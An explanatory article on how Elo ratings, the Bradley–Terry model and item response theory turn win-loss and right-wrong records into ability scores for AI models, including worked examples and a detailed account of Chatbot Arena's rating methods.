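# Elo Ratings and Item Response Theory in the Evaluation of AI Models

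## How win-loss and right-wrong records become ability scores

Elo ratings and item response theory (IRT) are statistical methods that turn records of success and failure into ability scores. Elo ratings come from chess and use wins, losses and draws. IRT comes from educational testing and uses a table of which test-takers got which questions right. AI researchers use these methods to estimate the ability of AI systems from tournaments between game-playing programs, public votes on which of two chatbots answered a prompt better, and language models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

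The two methods share a formula that is nearly a century old. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out in the late 1920s to rate chess players, at about the time the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model based on the normal curve. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. In the same year, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model. Allan Birnbaum and Frederic Lord developed the versions with more parameters.

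### Why raw percentages mislead

Suppose four AI systems play 88 games, with these results:

| Pairing | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40 | A wins 30, B wins 10 |
| B against C | 8 | B wins 6, C wins 2 |
| C against D | 40 | C wins 30, D wins 10 |

C has won 32 of its 48 games, or 67%, and B has won 16 of 48, or 33%. Yet B won six of its eight games against C. B's percentage is lower because B mostly played A and usually lost, while C mostly played D and usually won. A win percentage depends on the schedule as well as the player's strength, so comparing percentages removes the effect of schedule only when all players meet each other equally often.

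Tests have the same trouble when systems answer different questions. Here two systems have each answered 100 questions from a bank of easy and hard ones:

| System | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 of 80 right (75%) | 5 of 20 right (25%) | 65 of 100 |
| Q | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 58 of 100 |

Q did better on both the easy and the hard questions but still has the lower total. Incomplete records like this are common in AI evaluation. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use benchmark results for 172 AI models and 217,268 questions, and have to treat the questions a model never attempted as missing values.

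### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one number, its ability, with the symbol θ. The chance that i beats j depends only on the gap between their two abilities:

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. If p is the chance of a win, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of i beating j is θ_i − θ_j. A gap of zero means even chances. A gap of 1.10 logits means odds of e^1.10, or about 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance.

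In the four-system record, every pairing came out at 3 to 1, so the abilities are spaced 1.10 apart. With D at zero, C is at 1.10, B at 2.20 and A at 3.30. B is above C, consistent with the results of their own games. The fit also gives A a 96% chance of beating D, based on odds of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, although the two never played each other.

That last step uses additivity, the model's defining property. Odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so log-odds add. This is a strong claim about the world. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to the formula, beginning with additivity. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that assuming additivity and one strength number per competitor leads to Bradley–Terry. The paper also includes a simpler argument from Thomas Jech for the case where A and C can only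 be compared through B. His rule counts a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if C beats B and B beats A, and no result otherwise. The odds of a win for A under this rule are exactly A's odds against B times B's odds against C.

Real records rarely fit so neatly, and then one has to choose the abilities that fit best. The usual choice is maximum likelihood, meaning the abilities under which the observed results would have been most probable. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

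ℓ = Σ w_ij log P(i beats j)

with the sum running over every winner i and loser j. To find the top of this function, differentiate it with respect to each θ_i and set the result to zero. With n_ij for the number of games between i and j, what comes out is

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij P(i beats j)

The left side is the number of games i won, and the right side is the number of wins predicted from the fitted abilities, given i's opponents. At the best fit, the two are equal for every competitor. Hamilton and colleagues report a defence of this condition, which is that it would be odd to claim, based on the results alone, that a team should have expected more wins than it got. They add that this defence overlooks the bias that a finite set of games can introduce.

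A second small example shows what the condition leaves open. Three systems play ten games against each of the others. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 7–3. The totals are 14, 10 and 6. The best-fitting abilities are 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which predict 6.4 wins for A against B, 6.4 for B against C and 7.6 for A against C. A's predicted total is 6.4 + 7.6 = 14, as it should be, but no single pairing matches. If A is 7–3 against B and B is 7–3 against C, additivity calls for A to win about 84% of its games against C, and A won 70%. The fit splits the difference. (With ten games a pairing, luck could easily account for the mismatch. With ten thousand it could not.)

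These equations have no general closed-form solution, so software solves them iteratively. Zermelo's own method works on the strengths e^θ. It sets every strength to 1, then repeatedly replaces each one with the competitor's total wins divided by Σ_j n_ij / (strength_i + strength_j) until the values stop changing. For the three systems, the first pass gives 1.4, 1 and 0.6, and further passes settle on a ratio of about 1.78 between each system and the one ranked below it. Newer versions of the method converge faster.

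For a given schedule of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the abilities of AI systems from only each system's total wins. If A once beat B, B once beat C and C once beat A, reversing all three results changes no totals, so the estimated abilities stay the same. The fit therefore discards any information such cycles might contain.

A system that has won every game has no finite best-fitting ability, since a higher number always makes its record a little more probable. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting abilities exist exactly when, however the competitors are split into two groups, at least one member of each group has beaten a member of the other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). When the data don't meet this condition, analysts add a mild penalty on extreme abilities, which is equivalent to a prior belief that abilities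 are not enormous.

The model uses n − 1 free numbers to describe n competitors, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairings, each with its own true win probability. One dataset that Fang and colleagues list, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, covers 53 language models, so 52 numbers describe 1,378 possible pairings. A system can therefore be rated after being compared with only some of the others, provided the abilities fit the true win probabilities; if they don't, the 52 numbers cannot reproduce all 1,378 probabilities.

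### Elo ratings as a running update

An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry ability on another scale, with a quick way of revising it after each game. The scale uses powers of ten, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For players with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. The three systems above are 100 points apart. A draw counts as half a win, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The formula does not specify how often draws happen.

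A 400-point Elo advantage multiplies the odds of success by 10, and a one-logit advantage multiplies them by e, so one logit equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

The update rule follows from the likelihood in a few lines. Take a single game, let y be 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and let p be the predicted chance that A wins. The log-likelihood of this one result is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

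Now raise A's ability slightly. On the logistic curve, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), and when that goes into the derivative nearly everything cancels. What remains is y − p, the result minus the prediction. To climb the likelihood by a small step of size μ, add μ(y − p) to A's ability and subtract the same amount from B's. In Elo points, with K standing for 174 × μ, the step reads

new R_A = R_A + K(y − E_A)

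and this is Elo's rule. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, made the link explicit by treating K as the learning rate of a gradient method. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that it is exact for the logistic curve and for no other. Elo himself started from the normal curve, for which his rule is only an approximate gradient step, though in practice the difference is small.

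Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1600, with K = 32. The winner's expected score was 0.36 and the actual score was 1, so the winner gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. The ratings become roughly 1520 and 1580. If the favourite had won, it would have gained about 12 points and the other player would have lost 12.

Because the rule processes games one at a time, their order matters. If two players start at 1500 with K = 32 and each beats the other once, the winner of the first game ends at about 1498.5 and the winner of the second at about 1501.5. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two games rates them equally. Giving recent games more weight is useful for a person whose play improves over the years, but it only adds noise to the rating of an AI model that does not change. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) favors the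 Bradley–Terry fit when the full record is available. It also describes the standard way to put error bars on Elo ratings, which is to draw a new list of games at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recompute every rating, repeat the process 1,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Many leaderboards that report "Elo" ratings actually use a Bradley–Terry fit on the 400-point scale.

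A larger K makes ratings settle faster but fluctuate more. Szczecinski estimates that with K = 20, a rating needs roughly 70 to 100 games to settle and then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 42 points. With K = 60, it settles in about a third as many games, but the standard deviation rises to about 72 points. Two players' ratings should differ by at least √(174 × K) points, or about 59 points for K = 20, for 84% confidence that the higher-rated player is stronger. In the world chess federation's March 2026 list, neighbours in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart.

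The noise also makes the formula overestimate the higher-rated player's expected score, because part of a rating lead comes from luck that does not carry over to the next game. In Szczecinski's simulation of 30 players with K = 60, the actual results matched a scale about 1.45 times wider than the nominal one. On that wider scale, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 60%, compared with the 64% the formula predicts.

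Mark Glickman's Glicko system and Microsoft's TrueSkill store an uncertainty with each rating, which plain Elo does not. This lets a new player's rating change faster than an established player's.

### Item response models

For tests, the raw material is the response matrix: one row for each test-taker, one column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Testing specialists call a question an item, and the word also covers any other task with a scored answer. The Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model (1PL), gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

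P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half. If P's ability is set at 0, Q's ability is 1.10 logits, and the difficulty is −1.10 for the easy questions and 1.10 for the hard ones. These values reproduce all four percentages in the table, so the model fits the data for P and Q exactly.

The Rasch model allows items to differ in difficulty and in nothing else. Some questions, though, separate strong systems from weak ones sharply, while others are so noisy that strong systems get them right only slightly more often. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises near the item's difficulty:

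P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless candidate gets some answers right by luck. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, which for four options would be around 0.25:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a ceiling d below 1, for questions that even the best candidates sometimes miss, whether through a slip or because the wording is ambiguous:

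P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Setting d = 1 gives back the 3PL, then c = 0 the 2PL, then a = 1 the Rasch model. Here are the four curves for one item of difficulty 0, with discrimination 1.5, floor 0.25 and ceiling 0.95 where the model has them:

| Ability θ | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 1% | 26% | 26% |
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 29% | 28% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% | 39% | 38% |
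| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 99% | 94% |

The 2PL curve is steeper than the Rasch curve in the middle, so an answer to this item gives more information about a system of middling ability. At θ = 0, the 3PL model gives a 63% chance of a correct answer because it adds lucky guesses to what would otherwise be a 50% chance. Difficulty therefore equals the ability needed for a 50% chance only when the model ignores guessing.

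Fitting works much as it does for games. In the Rasch model, the likelihood equations again require the predicted number of right answers to equal the actual number, both for each system and for each question. A system that gets everything right has no finite ability estimate, for the same reason that an unbeaten player has no finite rating. Fang and colleagues note that estimating abilities and question parameters jointly can go wrong when questions vastly outnumber systems, or the reverse. A common remedy is to treat the abilities as draws from a bell curve and average over them while estimating the question parameters.

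Truong and Koyejo give the proof that in the Rasch model, the total number of right answers contains everything the answers reveal about ability, so accuracy loses no information when systems face the same questions. Accuracy does lose information in the 2PL, because the 2PL weights each right answer in proportion to the item's discrimination, while accuracy weights them all equally. In a test with two questions of difficulty 0, one with discrimination 2 and the other with 0.5, two systems that each get a different question right both score 50%. The best-fitting ability is 0.86 for the system that got the more discriminating question right and −0.86 for the other.

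Specialists disagree about what to do when questions differ in discrimination. Rasch's followers hold that measurement requires equal discrimination, and that a misfitting question should be removed from the test because it measures something else. Most other users of IRT keep the questions and fit whatever curve describes them. Truong and Koyejo recommend checking whether the Rasch model fits before trusting an aggregate score, and moving to a richer model when it does not. That seems right for AI benchmarks, because most benchmark writers did not have any item response model in mind.

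### Questions as opponents

The Rasch formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question's difficulty, b, in place of the opponent's ability. A test can therefore be treated as a tournament in which systems play only against questions. A right answer is a win for the system, a wrong answer is a win for the question, and the question's difficulty is its rating. These games connect all the systems and questions, so two systems can be compared without playing each other, and so can two questions.

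Hamilton and colleagues describe a second route, due to the psychometrician David Andrich, that turns test results into contests between systems. Two systems answer the same question, and only the cases where exactly one of them gets it right count. In the Rasch model, the chance that the successful system is Q is e^θ_Q / (e^θ_Q + e^θ_P), which does not depend on the question's difficulty. With the numbers above, on an easy question Q alone succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 and P alone with probability 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, a ratio of 3 to 1. On a hard question the probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, again 3 to 1. Results from a benchmark that fits the Rasch model can therefore be placed directly on an Elo scale, where Q leads P by about 191 points.

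Rasch thought this cancellation was the main purpose of the model. He called the property specific objectivity, meaning that the comparison of two test-takers should not depend on which questions were on the test. The property fails when items differ in discrimination. On an item with a = 1.5, the same gap between Q and P gives odds of 3^1.5, or about 5 to 1, so the size of Q's lead depends on the question.

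The same formula can be fitted to both kinds of record, but the resulting scores measure different abilities. Right-wrong records are marked against a fixed answer key, so their scores measure how well a system answers those questions. Win-loss records come from battles, in which a voter says which of two systems' answers to the same prompt they prefer, so their scores measure how well a system pleases those voters.

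### Fixing the zero and the unit

All these models predict outcomes from differences alone, so adding 5 to every ability in a Bradley–Terry fit, or to every ability and difficulty in a Rasch fit, changes no predicted probability. The data therefore cannot determine where zero is, and whoever fits the model has to choose it. Common choices are to make the abilities average zero or to fix one reference system at a set value. The 1500 used in chess ratings is a choice of this kind. A 1500 on one list cannot be compared with a 1500 on another unless the lists share competitors or, for tests, questions or test-takers.

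The 2PL model also leaves the unit of the scale open, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Analysts usually give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the test-takers. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average of the systems in the data, so dropping the weakest systems changes the number even though the remaining systems perform as before. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, and the Elo scale fixes it with the 400-point rule.

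In all of these models, differences between ratings can be read as log-odds of success, as long as the model fits. Ratios of ratings are meaningless, so a system rated 1400 is not twice as good as one rated 700. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints a passage in which Bradley and Terry advised making comparisons on the logarithms.

### What the models assume

Software will produce ability scores from any table of ones and zeros that meets the conditions for a finite fit, but users' interpretation of those scores is valid only if a few assumptions hold.

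The basic assumption for contests is transitivity, which means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample. Fang and colleagues use a stricter version, strong stochastic transitivity, under which A's chance against C must be at least as high as the larger of A's chance against B and B's chance against C. Bradley–Terry requires additivity, which is stricter still. The trio of 7–3 results above meets both forms of transitivity but breaks additivity, so a ranking can be correct even when the gaps between the ratings are wrong.

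For tests, *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) names three core assumptions of the 2PL. Monotonicity means that more ability never lowers the chance of a right answer. Unidimensionality means that a single ability per system accounts for its results, so one score cannot properly describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law. Local independence means that once a system's ability is known, its answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. Five questions about one passage can easily violate this assumption, since a system that misreads the passage may miss all five, and the fit will count one mistake as five pieces of evidence. When the three assumptions hold, abilities are comparable even between systems that answered different questions, which is what P and Q needed. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory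 Models and Bit Scales* (2024) points out that local independence follows from unidimensionality, strictly interpreted, because anything else that links two answers is a second dimension.

Comparing different groups of systems also requires invariance, the assumption that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every group of test-takers. Psychometricians call a violation differential item functioning, and test for it by checking whether people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. Among AI models, an obvious cause is contamination, where some models' training data included the test questions. Those questions are easier for these models than for equally able models trained without them, so no single value of b is correct for both groups.

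The usual analysis assumes that results are independent of one another. Fang and colleagues state explicitly that which competitors meet must not depend on how strong they are, a condition that is easy to miss. Votes must also reflect what voters thought of the answers, and nobody may choose which results to keep after seeing them.

Unlike chess players and pupils, many AI models give the same answer to the same question every time when run without randomness, as Truong and Koyejo observe. For these models, a 60% chance of a right answer has to describe how often systems of a given ability succeed on questions of a given difficulty, because repeated attempts at one question would all have the same result. The number therefore depends on the particular collection of systems and questions used to estimate it.

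## The case for ranking models by head-to-head votes and matches

Ranking programs by contest doesn't require an answer key. Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, but the rules determine who won the game, and a program that keeps beating strong opponents must be strong. Programmers have rated chess and Go engines from matches for decades, and the people who now rank chatbots by vote adopted the same reasoning and math.

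### Game-playing programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. To measure its strength, DeepMind ran a tournament among several versions of AlphaGo and the best existing Go programs, at five seconds a move, and fitted ratings to all the results at once with a Bradley–Terry program called BayesElo. This kind of fit determines only the differences between ratings, so DeepMind anchored the scale by giving Fan his existing rating of 2,908. The strongest version of AlphaGo was rated about 3,140.

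Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper on it reports that AlphaGo's ratings come out unrealistically high when they are based only on games between related programs, with no human games in the data. A new version may beat an old one by exploiting its habits, winning by a margin it could not repeat against other opponents, and a Bradley–Terry fit adds up these margins across successive versions. DeepMind therefore included the matches against Fan and against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Those matches add only ten games against two people, so the gaps between programs are measured far more precisely than their distance from humans.

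The rating gaps predicted results well. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, 327 points above the previous version, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. A gap of that size predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 in a 100-game match with two-hour time controls. The main appeal of a contest rating is that another match can test its predictions.

The size of an Elo lead depends on how draws are counted. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the engine Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Without the draws, its odds of winning are 26 to 1, which is a lead of about 565 Elo points. With each draw counted as half a win, AlphaZero scored 57%, which is a lead of 52 points. Both leads are correct, but the first measures performance only in games that had a winner, while the second measures it across all games. Ranking chatbots involves the same choice about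 how to count ties.

DeepMind avoided the anchoring problem in the video game StarCraft II by entering its program AlphaStar anonymously on the public ladder, where it earned a rating from games against people and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Kaggle's Game Arena, launched in August 2025, rates language models from games against each other, first at chess and later at poker and Werewolf. In the LLM Chess benchmark, models instead play a chess engine set to various strengths, which ties their ratings to a scale that chess players already use.

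### Users as referees

Most chatbot requests have no rules for deciding which response is best. Arena, the public site earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has the person who made the request choose the better response. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed benchmarks mostly use closed questions, that those questions can leak into training data, and that many real tasks have no definitive right answer. A live contest gets fresh prompts from people who want something done. It also has no maximum score, so one system can still beat another even if both answer every question on a benchmark correctly.

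The prompts do seem varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest held only about 1% of the total. The mix of prompts still matters, because one model's advantage over another can vary widely by topic. When GPT-4-Turbo judged responses to 30 sampled prompts per topic, an older GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A single rating averages over these differences, weighting topics by how often Arena's users happen to raise them.

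To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley re-judge 160 randomly chosen battles and asked them to check facts against outside sources. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such noise tends to shrink the gaps between models. Users and experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b, but it won 81% of the users' votes, compared with 87% and 89% of the two experts' verdicts. In Elo terms, its lead was about 254 points among users and 329 or 370 among the experts.

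### From votes to ratings

In an Arena battle, a user types any prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". Arena then reveals the models' names and, according to its *FAQ*, does not count votes cast after that.

Arena discards some votes before ranking models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one filter that thins out heavily repeated prompts, removing around 10% of votes, and another that removes prompts meant to reveal the models' identities ("What is your name?"), which account for under 4%. A third filter, added in September 2025, drops users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

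A vote between two models of very different strength adds little information, so the choice of pairs affects how many votes a ranking needs. Chiang and colleagues favoured the pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation built from real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate pairwise win rates to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The saving was much smaller for the ratings themselves, with 16,400 votes needed instead of 17,200. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) is simpler. Publicly available models mostly have equal chances of selection, with extra battles for new and leading ones. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking.

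Uneven sampling can bias the ratings only if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly true. Take the three systems from the previous section, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each by 7–3. With equal numbers of games, the fit puts A 200 points above C. If A and C had played a hundred times as many games as the other pairs, at the same 70% win rate, the lead would shrink to about 148 points, because that pairing would dominate the fit. To prevent this, Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs, which would restore the 200-point lead in this example.

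The fit itself is a logistic regression. Each battle becomes a row in a table with one column per model, holding +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. With y = 1 if the first model won, p for its predicted chance of winning and P for the chance of selecting that pair, the software finds the abilities that minimise

Σ (1/P) × [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

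Apart from the weights, this is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank* does the calculation, and anyone can run it on the votes Arena has released.

Multiplying the abilities by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant puts them on the Elo scale. The notebook reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) adds 1,000. The rescaling is purely cosmetic, as Arena says, but the choice of constant can confuse readers. The leader in Arena-Rank's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a rating of 1,124, while leaders on the live site are above 1,500, because the two lists use different constants.

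### Ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, like a draw in chess, which narrows the gaps between ratings. If a model wins 40% of its battles with a rival, ties 30% and loses 30%, its score is 55% and it leads by 35 Elo points. If ties are left out, it wins 4 of every 7 battles and leads by 50 points.

Arena's own tables show the effect. Arena publishes a version of the text ranking without ties, in which the top models have about a quarter fewer votes. The order hardly changes, but the leader is 36 points ahead of one Google model near tenth place, compared with 29 in the main table.

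Other models treat ties as a separate outcome. One of these, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, supposes that a judge cannot tell two answers apart when the difference between them is below a threshold η. The chance that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j − η))

with the same formula the other way round for j, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tried this on Arena's data and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the threshold differ between pairs cut the errors by two orders of magnitude. So how often two models tie depends on more than the gap in their abilities, and half-wins throw that information away. For a ranking this is a small loss. For predicting what a user will do next, it matters more.

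### Intervals and ranks

A rating from a finite number of votes is uncertain, and Arena publishes a 95% interval around each one. It used to compute these intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the ratings each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

The formula is a sandwich estimator. The textbook version assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true, whereas the sandwich version estimates the scatter of the votes from the data. As Chiang and colleagues point out, it therefore remains valid for large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, the interval covers the rating that an unlimited supply of similar votes would produce, but it doesn't show whether one number per AI model is enough.

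These were the top four in the text ranking that Arena showed on 18 November 2026:

| Rank | Maker | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The rank spread gives the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. The Anthropic model's interval runs from 1,501 to 1,513. Both Google models' intervals start above 1,513 and Meta's does not, so the Anthropic model's best possible rank is third.

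Arena used to publish only each model's best possible rank. LMArena acknowledged when it changed the method that this made new models look better than they should, because their few votes gave them wide intervals. The current rule is cautious and treats the first and third models as tied because their intervals overlap. They are 15 points apart, and if their errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about √(10² + 6²), or 12 points, so a direct comparison would show a real lead. With hundreds of models on the list, though, some differences will exceed their margins of error by chance, so the caution is reasonable.

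### Why Arena gave up sequential Elo

When Arena launched in 2023, it used the Elo procedure from chess, updating two models' ratings after each vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why LMSYS, the research group then running the site, abandoned it. The ratings fluctuated too much, and lowering K, the number that sets the size of each update, steadied them but made new models slow to reach accurate ratings. As a stopgap, LMSYS averaged the results from 1,000 shuffled orderings of the votes, which gave stable ratings but confidence intervals that were too wide.

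LMSYS had the full history of votes, and most of the models it ranked never changed, so it did not need to update ratings after each vote and switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The average ratings and the ranking stayed almost the same, and the confidence intervals improved.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the same problem by simulation in *Elo Uncovered*. They generated 1,000 results between two models, started both at 1,400, and replayed the results in different orders. When the better model won 60% of the time, its lead was stable. When it won 51% or 55%, a single ordering could leave the weaker model on top, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings mostly fixed the problem. A single ordering can mislead in such close matchups because a 51% win rate is worth only 7 points, far less than the random fluctuation that Szczecinski estimated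 for K = 20.

A very small K can also rank models in the wrong order. In one of their tests with three models, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, C finished about 19 points above B even after averaging over 100 orderings. With K = 16 and the same averaging, the order was right. This is probably because 1,000 games were too few for ratings that moved so slowly. B's rating had already dropped from its losses to A, but C's had not yet dropped to match.

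These results are evidence against updating ratings one game at a time, but people sometimes cite them as if they applied to all ratings based on head-to-head contests. Fitting ratings to the full record at once requires no K-factor, and the order of the games doesn't affect the result.

Bradley-Terry ratings assume that a model stays the same, but companies can change a model without changing its name. When LMSYS switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry ratings, it separated the previously pooled votes for two versions of GPT-4, and the March 2023 version scored 49 points higher than the June version. LMSYS could not say whether users actually preferred the older version, because the users might have changed over time and the older version had never faced the models that arrived after its retirement.

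### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or more neatly laid out. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, dealt with this by adding terms to the regression:

logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ_1 Δ_1 + γ_2 Δ_2 + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and each γ is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes. A model's θ then describes its expected performance if both answers had the same length and formatting. With this adjustment, GPT-4o mini, whose high rank had puzzled many users, fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude models rose.

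Style control is now the default for Arena's text ranking, and Arena has used the same method to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. In those battles, users favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to had an advantage, so Arena added a term for each bias.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed test of style control. It analysed 137,113 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. With the models' identities and other formatting held constant, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or about 30 Elo points. Also controlling for length and language reduced this to 11%, or 18 points. A more varied vocabulary was associated with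 17% higher odds and was almost unrelated to length.

Controlling for formatting alone produced ratings that correlated at 0.985 with the originals, but some models changed rank substantially. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, which used a different sample of votes and a different adjustment, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

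The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. Controlling for formatting removes a bias if good formatting sways voters regardless of content, but it removes part of what the ranking should measure if capable models organise their answers well because that makes the answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability measures that do not use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with formatting controlled and 0.64 with everything controlled. The formatting-controlled ranking had a lower correlation than the raw ranking on all seven measures, though the differences were within the margin of error.

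Style control clearly changes the rankings, but it hasn't been shown to make them a better measure of capability. An experiment that shows voters the same content in different layouts could settle the question. Until someone runs it, the authors' advice to publish both rankings side by side seems right. In their data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning in single-turn conversations and only 7% in longer ones, which is a hint that layout sways hasty judgements. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

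### The top of the ranking

In January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). These models form 90,951 possible pairs, most of which may have met rarely or never, since many older models left the site before newer ones arrived. The ranking depends on the Bradley–Terry model to compare models that have not met directly.

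Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. Here is its expected score against some of the others, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Opponent | Rank | Rating | Leader's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2 | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 4 | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8 | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 15 | 1,493 | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | – | 1,436 | 62.8% |
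| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | – | 1,305 | 78.2% |

If a quarter of votes are ties, an expected score of 51% could mean that the leader wins 38.5% of its battles with the runner-up, ties 25% and loses 36.5%. It would take on the order of 10,000 direct battles to distinguish that from an even match. Judging by these votes, a user would notice little difference among the top fifteen models in everyday chat.

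Single votes are also hard to predict. In the Compar:IA data, the fit with formatting terms correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of decisive battles. Adding every other measure of style raised that only to 64.2%, even though the researchers tested the fit on the same votes they had used to produce it. A contest rating predicts the share of battles a model will win over many battles, much as a chess rating does for a player's games.

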